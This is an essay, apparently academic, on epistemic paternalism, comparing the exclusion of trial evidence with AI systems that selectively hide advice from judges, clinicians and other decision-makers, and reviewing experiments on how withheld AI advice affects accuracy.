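Joshi sets aside autonomy and argues that people who interfere usually know too little to do any good. He illustrates this with a hypothetical murder. Mustard correctly believes that Wadsworth killed Green, who had discovered Wadsworth's insurance fraud, and he wants to persuade Peacock. Someone saw Scarlett leaving the mansion that evening, but Mustard doesn't tell Peacock because she knows about Scarlett's bitter divorce from Green, and he expects her to make too much of it. Peacock reaches the right conclusion about the murder. Unlike Mustard, though, she also knows that Scarlett works for an insurance company and has gambling debts. Had she known about the sighting, she would have worked out that Scarlett was part of the fraud.

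Joshi calls this kind of side effect an epistemic spillover. To avoid one, Mustard would have to know both the subject and what other evidence Peacock has. Joshi expects most spillovers to be harmful, since people are generally good at seeing what new evidence supports. He thinks someone who withholds evidence is partly responsible for the results, so Mustard would share the blame if Peacock's silence about the fraud led the authorities to convict an innocent person.

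Joshi's main concern is public policy, where one finding may bear on economics as well as climate science and few experts know both fields. He makes an exception for trials because guilt matters far more than anything else the jurors might come to believe, and because they can look into whatever they like afterwards. This is convincing for side issues, such as a juror's general opinion of the defendant, but not if the missing item affects the verdict in another way, as the burglar's conviction would if it explained how a witness met him. Courts have some protection against this because lawyers on both sides know the case and can point out such connections before the judge rules, whereas Peacock had no chance to tell Mustard about Scarlett's debts.

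Simpson argues that people's inquiries differ too much for anyone to help them reliably without asking. He starts from the view, which Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij both accept, that a true belief benefits someone only if it bears on a question that interests her. As an example of a truth that doesn't benefit his readers, he tells them how many people attended an Australian football match in 1998. He then imagines a reader looking for library books on the Vietnam War, and a well-informed stranger who hides the least reliable book before she gets to the shelf. This may help her, but interests change during an inquiry, and if she becomes curious about a related subject, the book might be a good place to start. The stranger could have found this out by talking to her.

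People also have limited time and energy. At any moment, a person may gain more from thinking over what she already knows than from learning something new, and she can usually judge this better than an outsider. Simpson compares a good helper to a chess coach, who knows much more than the player but lets her say whether she is in the right frame of mind to study new openings. He claims only that consulting people generally works better. He concedes that helpers can sometimes learn about a person's interests without consulting her, and that nobody can talk privately with everyone who is wrong about climate change.

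He doesn't apply the argument to trials, because the question the jury must answer is settled in advance. A juror can't decide halfway through a burglary case to investigate something else. Consulting her also wouldn't remove the reason for withholding the defendant's record. Some American courts let jurors submit written questions for witnesses, which the judge screens first. If a juror asks whether the defendant has been in trouble before, she has made clear that she wants to know, but the judge will normally still refuse to put the question.

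## Does withholding AI advice improve human decisions?

Hiding some of an AI system's advice can make people's decisions more accurate on average, but only a few experiments have tested this, and their results differ. In two of them, withholding advice was associated with more missed cases (defendants who broke their release terms and patients who needed treatment). People also react to being told that a system has withheld advice, so they don't always decide as they would without AI.

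### How a learned advice policy works

Suppose a participant in Noti and Chen's experiment reads about a 35-year-old man arrested for a property crime, who has ten earlier arrests, three convictions and no missed court dates. She estimates a 60% chance that he will break his release terms. The risk model, trained on the records of 47,141 defendants released before trial, estimates 40%. The advice policy then predicts which estimate will be closer to the truth, and shows her the model's estimate only if that prediction favours the model strongly enough.

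The policy is a random forest that combines the outputs of 400 decision trees. It learned from earlier predictions by other people, a third of which had been less accurate than the risk model's. Noti and Chen enlarged this training set to 81,058 predictions by copying defendants with slightly altered ages and simulating additional human predictions. For each new case, the forest produces a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the risk model is to be more accurate than the person, and the system shows the advice if the score is above 0.42. Noti and Chen chose this cut-off so that the share of cases with advice would be about the same as the share of training predictions for which the risk model had been more accurate.

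The policy therefore separates good advice from bad for the human decision-maker, though imperfectly. In the experiment, it made the right choice 74% of the time, but in about a third of the cases where it showed advice, the participant's own answer had been at least as accurate as the advice.

### Better scores, by a small margin

Noti and Chen randomly assigned 1,096 people to five conditions. Each person judged 50 defendants and earned more for accurate predictions. A prediction's score was 1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so a perfect prediction scored 1. In the last two columns of the table, any prediction above 30% counts as high risk.

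| When participants saw the risk model's estimate | Average score | Rated high risk among defendants who kept their terms | Rated low risk among defendants who broke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| At random, in about a quarter of cases | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always, after their first answer | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the learned policy chose to show it | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
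| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

Participants with the learned policy scored significantly better than those who always saw the estimate. Both groups gave their own answer first, so the difference isn't due to the delay. But the gain was only 0.011, while always seeing the estimate raised scores by 0.051 over never seeing it. Hiding estimates at random produced lower scores than showing them all, so any benefit depends on which estimates are hidden.

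None of these scores is impressive. About 30% of released defendants break their terms, so someone who answered 30% every time, without reading the descriptions, would have scored about 0.78 or 0.79. The risk model scored only 0.80. On their own, people did much worse than if they had always answered 30%, and the learned policy raised their scores to roughly that level.

Noti and Chen also report a linear score, which subtracts the difference instead of its square. On this measure the learned policy's lead over constant advice is larger, 0.622 to 0.578, and its users slightly outperformed the risk model. But the linear score rewards low guesses. If a defendant has a 30% chance of breaking his terms, an honest answer of 30% scores 0.58 on average, while an answer of zero scores 0.70. The squared score doesn't have this flaw, so it is the better measure.

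### Why more violations went unnoticed

The learned policy changed the kinds of mistakes people made more than it changed their scores. If 300 of 1,000 defendants would break their terms, the rates in the table imply that people who always see the estimate wrongly rate about 266 of the other 700 as high risk and miss about 125 of the 300. With the learned policy, they wrongly rate 160 as high risk and miss 154, so there are 106 fewer false alarms and 29 more missed violations. A court would prefer constant advice if it thought a missed violation was about four times as bad as a false alarm.

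The way the researchers labelled their training data probably explains much of this. They compared each prediction with what the defendant went on to do, counted as 100% if he broke his terms and 0% if he didn't. If the true risk for the man with ten arrests is 40%, as the risk model estimated, the participant who answered 60% was 20 points too high. The model's 40% will be closer than her answer to the outcome if he keeps his terms, which has a 60% chance, so a well-trained policy shows it to her. A participant who answers 20% is 20 points too low, but the model's 40% will be closer to the outcome only if he breaks his terms. That has a 40% chance, just below the cut-off, so the policy hides the estimate.

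Both participants are equally far from the right answer and have the same expected score, yet the policy corrects only the one who was too harsh. Since most defendants comply with their terms, a policy trained on this label will tend to show estimates that lower people's predictions and hide estimates that raise them. This should lead to fewer false alarms and more missed violations, which is what happened. A different label, such as how much adopting the estimate would improve a person's expected score, wouldn't have this bias.

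For the same reason, the bottom row of the table is hard to use as a target. Noti and Chen treat it as an upper limit on what a better-trained policy could achieve. But that policy used the actual outcomes, and it showed an estimate higher than the participant's only if the defendant had broken his terms. A participant who worked this out could have safely answered 100% whenever she saw an estimate higher than her own. A policy that has to decide before the outcome is known can't give her that clue.

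Errors changed differently for black and white defendants. False alarms dropped from 46% to 32% for black defendants and from 30% to 13% for white defendants. Missed violations rose from 39% to 50% for black defendants, but for white defendants the rise from 51% to 55% was not statistically significant. Participants could see each defendant's race, although the risk model couldn't use it.

### People follow rare advice more readily

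Participants who saw the estimate every time adopted it exactly in 31% of the cases where it differed from their own answer. Under the learned policy, participants adopted 74% of the estimates they saw. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, and suggest that people get used to constant advice and stop paying attention. Among participants who saw advice at random, those who happened to receive less of it followed it more often, which gives this explanation some support.

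The wording may also have contributed to the gap. Under the learned policy, participants read that their prediction was likely to have a high error and were advised to "improve" it to the model's figure, while people in the always-shown condition saw only the figure. But participants who received advice at random also read a neutral message, and they adopted 68% of the estimates, so the stronger wording probably accounts for little of the gap. Whatever the cause, a policy that makes people more responsive to advice also makes its mistakes more harmful, because people are more likely to follow the bad estimates it shows them.

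Hiding advice may also help people keep judgements they would abandon if they saw a machine's estimate. The risk model never predicted a risk of zero. People who saw no advice predicted zero in about 11% of cases, and those predictions were more accurate than their average. Among people who always saw the estimate, the share of zeros fell to 2%. With the learned policy, it stayed at 11%. Judges who always see a tool's score could gradually come to assess risk the way the tool does, and courts would then lose some of the independent judgement they rely on judges to provide.

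The participants weren't judges, and they read only seven facts about each defendant. The experiment also provides little evidence about how people interpret missing advice. When the policy withheld an estimate, the participant's answer was already final, so she couldn't change it in response. At most, repeated withholding could encourage her to trust her first impressions on later cases.

### What people make of a withheld prediction

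Theories of advice often assume that silence has no effect of its own. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models a machine that can advise a person or stay silent at each of a series of decisions, such as those a driver makes. In this model, a person who receives no advice acts exactly as she would have without the machine. For each situation, the model includes the probability that the person will follow a given piece of advice. To keep the machine from advising too often, the model subtracts a fixed penalty, β, from its reward each time it gives advice. The best policy then advises only where doing so, and advising well from then on, would improve the expected total result by at least β compared with staying silent to the end. An expert gets little advice because there is little to improve, and so does someone who would ignore it.

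Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. Wildlife researchers use motion-triggered cameras, and most of the pictures are empty. An AI system can discard the clearly empty ones and pass the doubtful ones to a person. In their plan, it would pass on about 1% of the images, cutting human work from roughly 300 hours a month to about three.

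They showed 198 online participants 80 photographs that the system had found doubtful, and asked whether each contained an animal. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions:

- With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time.
- With a notice that the AI had deferred, but without its prediction, they were right 61.9% of the time.
- With the prediction alone, they were right about 56% of the time.
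- With both the notice and the prediction, they were right about 59% of the time.

(The last two figures follow from the combined averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) Participants did best when they were told that the AI was unsure but weren't shown its guess. The researchers suspect that the notice alerted participants to a difficult photograph and made them look harder, but they didn't measure how long anyone looked. This result is the most direct evidence that notice of withholding matters, because every participant judged some photographs with only a notice and others with no message, assigned at random.

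The experiment was a limited test of hiding useful advice, because the researchers chose the 80 photographs so that the system was right on half of those with an animal and half of those without. Its predictions therefore carried no information about whether a photograph contained an animal (a likelihood ratio of 1) and would have been irrelevant under Rule 401. Seeing a bare prediction still cut participants' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on the photographs the system got wrong, and raised it by only 5.1 points on those it got right. The photographs the system got wrong tended to be hard for people too, so participants saw its mistakes when they were least sure of themselves. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the pattern to hold for every task or for people with more expertise.

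### Clinicians who undertreated

Doctors rarely face a single yes-or-no question, and an AI system may answer some of their questions and not others. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians from nine American states and 45 cases based on real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own treatment, so clinicians made three decisions about each patient.

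Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, an AI system scored each condition from 0 to 100. One group of clinicians saw all the scores. For the other group, the system held back scores that were likely to mislead and showed a message that the model "defers to you". Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral gave no information about whether the patient had the condition.

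The results below cover only the decisions for which the system had a misleading score to hold back.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated patients who didn't need it | Failed to treat patients who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The misleading score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A notice that the model had deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Misleading scores clearly harmed decisions. Withholding them brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the patients who needed treatment, about as many as when they saw the misleading score. In this illness, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one, so a hospital could reasonably judge that withholding the scores had corrected the less important of the two errors.

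It is less certain that withholding improved accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI group's decisions with those made without AI, but report no test of the difference between the two AI groups (50% and 55%). The fall from 62% without AI to 55% with withholding wasn't statistically significant. The decisions without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected that comparison, though the order can't explain a difference between the two AI groups. The system withheld 28 of its 135 scores, so a gain of five points on those would raise accuracy across all 135 by about one point, assuming that accuracy on the other 107 stayed the same.

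These figures come from nearly a best case for choosing what to hide. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to pick out wrong scores to withhold, and added a few correct ones to make the system imperfect. Only about 10% of the withheld scores were right, compared with 91% of those shown. A hospital would have to predict which scores were wrong, and would sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice.

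The undertreatment arose from how clinicians reacted to a missing score, not from a bad choice of which scores to hide. Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the instructions. Or the scores they could see may have drawn their attention, since a doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia already has an explanation for the patient's breathing problems. Souter expected jurors to wonder what a court was keeping from them. These clinicians also seem to have drawn their own conclusions about what was withheld, mostly that there was nothing to treat.

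Some of this effect may fade with practice. The rate of missed treatment was 13 points higher with deferrals than without AI among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, but only two points higher among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not be the reason. Clinicians also rated cases with a deferral as slightly more difficult, which fits the idea that a deferral notice warns people of a hard case. Such a warning seemed to help in the wildlife experiment.

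Dropping the notice might not help a hospital avoid the problem, because clinicians who expect three scores and see two will know that one is missing. Jabbour and colleagues had no group that lost a score without a notice, so their results can't show whether the notice or the missing score caused the harm.

### When showing the advice works as well or better

Whether advice helps can also depend on how confident the AI is. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. They judged the radiologists' accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

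The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their average performance. The estimates helped when the AI was highly confident and hurt when it was uncertain. The clinical history also helped the radiologists, so they had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which can't by itself make advice harmful, since a person who moves too little towards a good estimate still ends up closer to the truth. They also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Lempert's juror makes the same mistake by counting a second fingerprint from the same hand as fresh evidence. Because of this second mistake, even good advice can make a person's decision worse.

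The researchers then used these readings to work out who should diagnose each case, given the AI's estimate. In most cases the best choice was the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and seldom the two together. This supports hiding the AI's estimate from the radiologist in some cases, but the researchers didn't try the arrangement on new readings. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) doesn't provide an independent trial either, because it reuses the readings of 159 of these radiologists to choose among the same three options.

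A later project did test its recommendations, and found less reason to hide information. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people online to judge whether statements were true, with help from an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They first measured V(x), the chance that a person judges correctly after seeing an estimate of x. The shape of this function determines whether hiding estimates makes people's judgments more accurate.

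Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI gives half of the statements a 50% chance of being true and the other half a 90% chance. People who see these estimates judge 60% of the first group and 84% of the second correctly, or 72% overall. If the system instead reports the average, 70%, for every statement, people may be right only 68% of the time. Hiding the difference lowers accuracy here because V, people's accuracy as a function of the estimate they see, is convex, so its value at an average estimate is no higher than the average of its values at the separate estimates. If V were concave, some hiding would help. This could happen if a confident AI made people lazy.

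*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) found that V was convex. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the information helped more than the reduced effort hurt. The calculation assumes that V stays the same whichever policy the system uses, so a second round tested this assumption with new policies. The plan was for 2,000 people to judge eight statements under each policy. The results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

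When people had to make every decision, they did significantly worse with none of the AI's estimates than with all of them. Showing only three signals, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well as showing exact figures. The best arrangement let the AI judge the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its estimates. Hiding the estimates for the remaining statements made no detectable difference, because they added little information when the AI was unsure.

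These results are consistent with those for the learned policy for defendants. Agarwal and colleagues studied systems that decide what to show from the AI's estimate alone. Noti and Chen's policy also used the person's first answer, so it could hide an estimate from people who were likely to be right and show it to the others. In both experiments, people who always saw the advice did better than people who never saw it. The fact-checking results count against a simpler rule that hides a given estimate from everyone, at least in a task where people gain more from the estimates than they lose by making less effort.

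The convex shape is also not universal. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), who found that people did better with a plain recommendation than with the AI's full estimate. People in that experiment had no information that the AI lacked, so letting the AI decide alone would have been better still. People in the fact-checking task did have such information.

That advantage is shrinking. The fact-checking AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, and the radiologists used an image classifier from 2019. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol checked the same statements. The best arrangement would still leave a substantial share of the statements to people, though much less than before, and would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

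## Which justifications for excluding evidence carry over to AI advice?

The main accuracy argument for excluding evidence is that people give it too much weight. This argument can also justify hiding AI advice, but only from someone who tends to follow the advice when they shouldn't. The other arguments carry over less well. Limited attention is a better reason to delay advice than to hide it. Courts also exclude evidence to protect defendants or deter misconduct, but a policy designed to make one person more accurate will do either only by accident.

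### A judge and her risk tool

A hypothetical judge decides whether to release defendants until their trials. She reads each file, hears the lawyers, and enters a tentative decision and how sure she is of it. A risk tool then scores the defendant and recommends release or detention. The system hides the score if a second model, trained on her past decisions, predicts that she will decide better without it. The court's administrators installed the system without consulting her.

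*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes a similar advisor that estimates how likely a particular person is to accept a recommendation that contradicts her own view, given her confidence and the confidence the system reports in its advice. It treats withholding advice as equivalent to recommending her first judgement.

Assume that the recommendation makes no difference when the judge already agrees with it. If she disagrees, exactly one of the two is right, since there are only two options. (Here "right" means the decision the law would require if everyone knew the true risk.) Let c be the chance that the tool is right when it contradicts her, g the chance that she accepts a good recommendation, and b the chance that she accepts a bad one. Showing the recommendation corrects her decision with probability c × g and spoils it with probability (1 − c) × b, so the system should hide it if:

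(1 − c) × b > c × g

Suppose an AI tool is right in 60% of its disagreements with a decision-maker, but she accepts 30% of its correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. Showing her the recommendations corrects 18% of these decisions and makes 24% wrong, so hiding them is better even though the tool is usually right when they disagree. If the tool is right in only 40% of disagreements, but she accepts 80% of its correct recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, showing them corrects 32% of the decisions and makes 30% wrong. Showing them is then slightly better, even though the tool is usually wrong when they disagree.

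If a judge accepts good and bad recommendations equally often, hiding them helps only if the tool is wrong more than half the time. Her excessive trust alone is therefore no reason to hide advice that is usually right.

### Arguments about how the judge reasons

The overweighting argument applies only if the judge follows the tool in the wrong cases often enough to meet that condition. A court could investigate this by showing the judge scores in randomly chosen cases and hiding them in the rest. It would struggle to say which individual recommendations were wrong, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The condition is plausible for some people, since misleading scores clearly harmed clinicians' decisions. But Noti and Chen warn that their results, from online workers, may not hold for judges.

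She might also count a defendant's convictions twice, once from the file and once through the score. Telling her what the score already includes might prevent this without hiding anything. Joshi discusses a remedy of this kind, proposed by the philosopher Endre Begby, in which an expert who expects people to overrate some evidence tells them that the research already accounts for it.

The argument about attention holds only if seeing the score makes the judge study the file less and the file contains something the score leaves out. A court could check the first point by recording how long she spends on files. The danger is real in other kinds of work. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites a study in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. But this judge decides before the tool gives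 its answer, and most of the benefit comes from that order, because the score can't distract her from a file she has already read. She might still skimp on the file because she expects a score later, though the chance of not getting one gives her some reason to read it properly.

Souter feared that a conviction would make jurors want to punish a bad man. A high risk score may instead tempt a judge to protect herself. If she releases a defendant against the tool's recommendation and he commits a serious crime, people will blame her, so she may detain him even though she correctly thinks the risk is low enough for release. Buijsman and colleagues describe similar pressure on doctors from NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids is addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk losing their licences and being prosecuted.

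A court could look for this pressure by comparing the judge's decisions when the score goes on the record with those she makes when it doesn't. Hiding the score from her would relieve the pressure only if her critics couldn't find it later. A more direct remedy would be to stop treating disagreement with the tool as misconduct.

A decision would also rest on an improper basis if the person making it reacted to a risk score differently because of the defendant's race. Noti and Chen found such a difference among people who always saw the score, but found none among people for whom a learned policy determined when the score appeared. Hiding some scores may therefore help, although Noti and Chen trained the policy only for accuracy.

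### Arguments about other people

The character rule mostly protects defendants, but the judge's tool can hide low scores as well as high ones. If the judge is inclined to detain a man and the tool hides his low score, he loses evidence that might have freed him. To protect defendants, the tool would have to hide mainly scores that would have led to unjust detention. A court can count how many hidden scores were high but can't tell in each case whether detention would have been unjust. Noti and Chen's policy probably did favour defendants, but only as a side effect of how they labelled its training data.

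Nance's argument about incentives would apply if hiding risk scores led lawyers to bring better evidence. But lawyers don't produce the scores, and if they don't know whether the judge will see one, they have little reason to prepare differently. A court could compare the evidence lawyers bring before and after it starts hiding scores, but the evidence probably wouldn't improve much. Hiding scores may also weaken the developer's incentive to improve the tool, because judges can't complain about errors in scores they don't see.

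Suppose a developer unlawfully used sealed juvenile records to calculate scores. To deter such misconduct, courts would have to refuse every score based on those records, however accurate. But under the judge's policy, she would see such a score whenever it was likely to help. A court could also ban these scores outright, though that would be a separate rule with a different purpose.

| Justification | What must be true in the example | Can a court measure it? | Does it hold? |
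|---|---|---|---|
| Overweighting | She follows the tool too often in the wrong cases | Partly, with a randomised trial | Plausible but unproven |
| Costly attention | The score makes her study the file less | Yes | Mostly not, because she decides first |
| Improper aims | The score gives her an unlawful reason to detain | Partly | Possibly, but there are more direct remedies |
| Protecting the defendant | Hidden scores would mostly have led to unjust detention | Partly | Only by accident |
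| Incentives for the parties | Hiding scores brings better evidence to court | With difficulty | Probably not |
| Deterring misconduct | Developers gain nothing from unlawful data | Yes, by checking which scores the policy shows | No |

### A tool can change its own output

A developer can change a risk score or the text displayed with it, whereas a trial judge can't edit an old conviction to make it less misleading. Suppose the tool recommends detention, the judge leans towards release, and, according to the second model, she is right in 70% of cases like this. The system could hide the score, or it could tell her that the tool recommends detention but that her own judgement has usually been better in such cases. The second option would give her more information, all of it accurate.

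Hiding a score is therefore necessary only if the decision-maker would misuse it even after it was corrected and explained. In *Old Chief*, the Supreme Court compared the record of conviction with other ways of proving the same point. A developer has many more alternatives than the prosecutor had, so hiding a score should require a stronger justification.

### Predicting for one judge and one case

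A rule of evidence covers a whole category, so it excludes some past convictions that jurors would have used well. A policy tailored to one judge could avoid excluding some useful evidence. It also fits Croce's view that anyone who interferes needs good reasons to think the particular person will benefit.

But one judge provides little data. Suppose she decides 500 cases a year and the tool contradicts her in 100 of them. If she accepts half of those recommendations, the margin of error on her acceptance rate is about 10 percentage points. To predict her response in a particular case, the model has to sort those 100 cases by type and by how sure she was. In a group of 20, the margin is about 22 points. The developer can add data from other judges, but then the predictions will partly reflect how judges in general behave.

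The judge may also behave differently once the system starts hiding scores. Noti and Chen's participants followed advice much more readily when it was rare than when it was constant, so a model trained on her responses to constant advice could underestimate how often she will follow a bad recommendation.

Joshi's worry about what a controller may not know applies here too. The model's inputs include the file and the judge's past decisions, but not what the defendant's sister told the court that morning. The score may also be relevant to another question, such as whether a released defendant should report to an officer every week. And two defendants with identical files may be treated differently because only one of their judges sees the score. A rule of evidence at least applies in both courtrooms, even though judges already differ in how they decide.

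### An expert who must answer for the result

Bullock calls epistemic paternalism soft if it targets people who can't make sound decisions about their own inquiry, and hard if it targets people whose decisions deserve respect. Hiding scores from a judge is hard epistemic paternalism. Her expertise doesn't rule it out, because she can know the law on pretrial release without knowing when a statistical model goes wrong.

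Unlike jurors, the judge may have to explain why she released a man, and people will blame her if he attacks someone. If the court's own system had rated him very dangerous and hidden the rating from her, she would have to answer for a decision she made without information the court held.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that even a highly reliable system's output should be weighed with the user's other reasons, not replace them. In Lange's view, users should normally defer to such a system except when the question lies outside its tested domain, it makes recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence it probably didn't consider. The judge may be the only person who can check whether a score left out evidence, and she can't do so if the score is withheld from her.

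On one view, which Lange rejects, people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a more reliable source, because combining the two only lowers accuracy. That view is somewhat plausible if the judge combines them badly, as the radiologists did. Hiding the score stops her from combining them. If she agreed to this in advance, as Bernal and Axtell say scientists do in blinded experiments, she would have little reason to complain, but the defendant would not have agreed to it.

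### What she can't learn from hidden scores

A juror who never hears about the burglar's conviction misses little that would help her later, because she may never sit on another jury, but the judge uses the same tool for years and needs to learn when it errs. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 700 are right, and the system hides 300, including 200 wrong ones. The judge sees 700 recommendations, of which 600 are right, so the tool appears to be 86% accurate when its overall accuracy is 70%. The 86% is correct for the recommendations she sees, but she will overestimate the tool's accuracy if she moves to a court that shows every recommendation.

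Buijsman and colleagues think people who use AI already get too few signs that it has failed. You can see that a shovel is broken, and pilots learn what each warning light means, but a wrong output from an AI system often looks like a right one, so users can't tell when to rely on the system and when to question it. Hiding a doubtful score from a judge may prevent one mistake, but it also removes an example that could have helped the judge spot the next one.

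Showing every score can also damage the judge's skills. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with support systems were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another study, people who had classified medical images with help from a biased AI kept making more errors after the researchers took it away. Croce mentions a teacher who withholds the tools for solving a geometry problem so that a student will develop her own analytical skills. Hiding scores might help the judge in a similar way.

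Noti and Chen found limited support for this. Participants' first answers were at least as accurate as the risk model's in 62% of cases with the learned policy, 58% when they always saw the estimate and 52% when they never did. With the learned policy, this share rose during the session, so the policy showed less advice. But the first answers improved only weakly when measured against what the defendants actually did. An answer identical to the model's counts as "at least as accurate", so some participants may just have learned to match the model's answers.

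Under this policy, the judge sees the score where her own judgement is weak, which can help her learn about her own mistakes. She learns little about the tool's mistakes, because the score is hidden where the tool is weak. A court could teach her much of what she misses by showing her each hidden score once her decision is final, and later telling her how the defendants she released behaved.

### Nobody argues before the system hides a score

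Lawyers can argue over whether to admit the burglar's conviction before a trial judge excludes it, but nobody can do the same for the risk score because the system applies the policy automatically.

Argument is most useful when someone knows a fact that is missing from the data. NarxCare uses a person's whole history of buying medication, which can include painkillers for a pet, without taking the reason for a purchase into account. A defence lawyer might know that her client missed two court dates because he was in hospital. A prosecutor might know why a score that the policy treats as doubtful is right in this case. The lawyers could put these points to an official other than the judge, who would decide whether the judge sees the score. This would keep screening separate from deciding, as Wistrich and colleagues recommend, but it would add a step to every case.

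### Are average gains enough?

In the example, the system interferes only with the judge's inquiry, so Ahlstrom-Vij's first condition is met if she is highly likely to benefit. If hiding scores corrects 30 of her decisions a year and makes 20 others wrong, she benefits because her beliefs become more accurate overall. The condition is therefore easier to meet for her than for a rule of evidence, which affects thousands of jurors.

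But the 20 spoiled decisions harm other people. A defendant jailed needlessly for weeks gains nothing from the 30 corrected decisions. His interests are a reason against hiding the score, so the policy fails Ahlstrom-Vij's second condition, which allows no such reasons.

One could defend the policy by replying that it gives every defendant a better chance of a correct decision before anyone knows whose decision will get worse, but this holds only if the gains and losses are spread evenly. Suppose that 25 of the 30 corrected decisions concern men and 15 of the 20 spoiled ones concern women. Women then lose 15 correct decisions and gain only five, so they can object to the policy from the start. Average gains are enough only if they also appear within each group that the court can identify.

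The policy must also do better than the alternatives, including showing every score after the judge's first decision. Noti and Chen's policy did only slightly better than that alternative, and the participants were lay people, so these results don't make it "highly likely" that a judge would benefit. A successful trial with this judge could at least meet Croce's looser requirement.

### The best cases for and against AI curation

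The best argument for AI curation is that courts can test it against outcomes. Nobody knows for certain whether the burglar was guilty, so a court can't check whether hiding his conviction led to the right verdict. But a court that hides risk scores can show them all in randomly chosen cases and compare the results. Suppose that in 1,000 cases with the policy, judges release 700 defendants, of whom 140 break their terms. In 1,000 cases with every score shown, they release 650, of whom 135 do. Under the policy, 50 more people are released and five more break their terms.

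The court can make this comparison without knowing what any detained defendant would have done. It still has to decide whether the trade is worthwhile, and it would need many more cases to be sure that such small differences weren't due to chance. One judge with 500 cases a year would take four years to decide even these 2,000, so the court would have to pool results from many judges.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrable competence and falsifiability among the properties AI systems need for people to trust them as sources and curators of knowledge. A policy that courts tested in this way, and dropped if it failed, would have a better claim to both properties than most rules of evidence do.

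The best argument against AI curation is that it weakens the judge's control over her own work. Buijsman and colleagues hold that a skilled person's autonomy depends on being able to make informed judgements and form her own values in her field. If she can't notice a change in her values, she can't decide whether to accept it. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with help from a language model that was biased for or against it. The participants' own opinions tended to follow the bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and 30% when it didn't.

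Selective hiding could be even harder to notice, because every score the judge sees is genuine. Administrators worried about crowded jails could set the policy to hide more of the high scores. The judge might then release more defendants without realising that anyone had influenced her. Noti and Chen acknowledge that people could misuse such systems to bias decisions. Aird (2022), in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, argues that the institutions powerful enough to control information on a wide scale seem the least suited to doing so.

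Showing every score without comment can also erode skill, so this objection doesn't support doing that. Buijsman and colleagues prefer warnings, for example when a case is unlike those in the system's training data, though they admit the evidence for these is still lacking. They also recommend giving people and AI systems independent tasks. In a breast cancer study they cite, one radiologist and an AI system screened patients separately, and the hospital did further tests if either found a possible cancer. This approach detected cancer better than the usual pair of radiologists and took much less work.

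A court could similarly have one judge decide every case without seeing the tool's score, and ask a second judge to review the cases where the first judge's decision conflicts strongly with the score. The first judge would know in advance that she wouldn't see any scores, and she couldn't infer anything about a particular defendant from the absence of one.

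## Who makes the rules of exclusion, and who can contest them?

Judges and lawyers draft the American federal rules of evidence over several years, mostly in public, and a defendant who loses a ruling under those rules can usually appeal. A developer can write a learned advice policy in private and change it by retraining, and the affected person may never find out that it withheld anything. Courts could narrow this gap by recording hidden scores and letting lawyers see them, but the companies that own these systems have often resisted disclosure.

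### Making a federal rule

Under the Rules Enabling Act, which dates from 1934, the Supreme Court issues rules of procedure and evidence for the federal courts. In practice the Court does little of the writing. A new rule normally goes through these steps:

1. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafts a rule with an explanatory note. Its members are judges and lawyers, including a Justice Department official and a federal public defender.
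2. The Standing Committee, which supervises this committee and four others like it, decides whether to publish the draft.
3. Anyone may send in comments, usually for six months, and the advisory committee can hold public hearings.
4. The advisory committee drops the draft, studies it further or approves it. An approved draft returns to the Standing Committee and then goes to the Judicial Conference.
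5. If the Conference agrees, the Supreme Court can adopt the rule and send it to Congress by May 1.
6. The rule takes effect on December 1 unless Congress passes a law to stop or change it.

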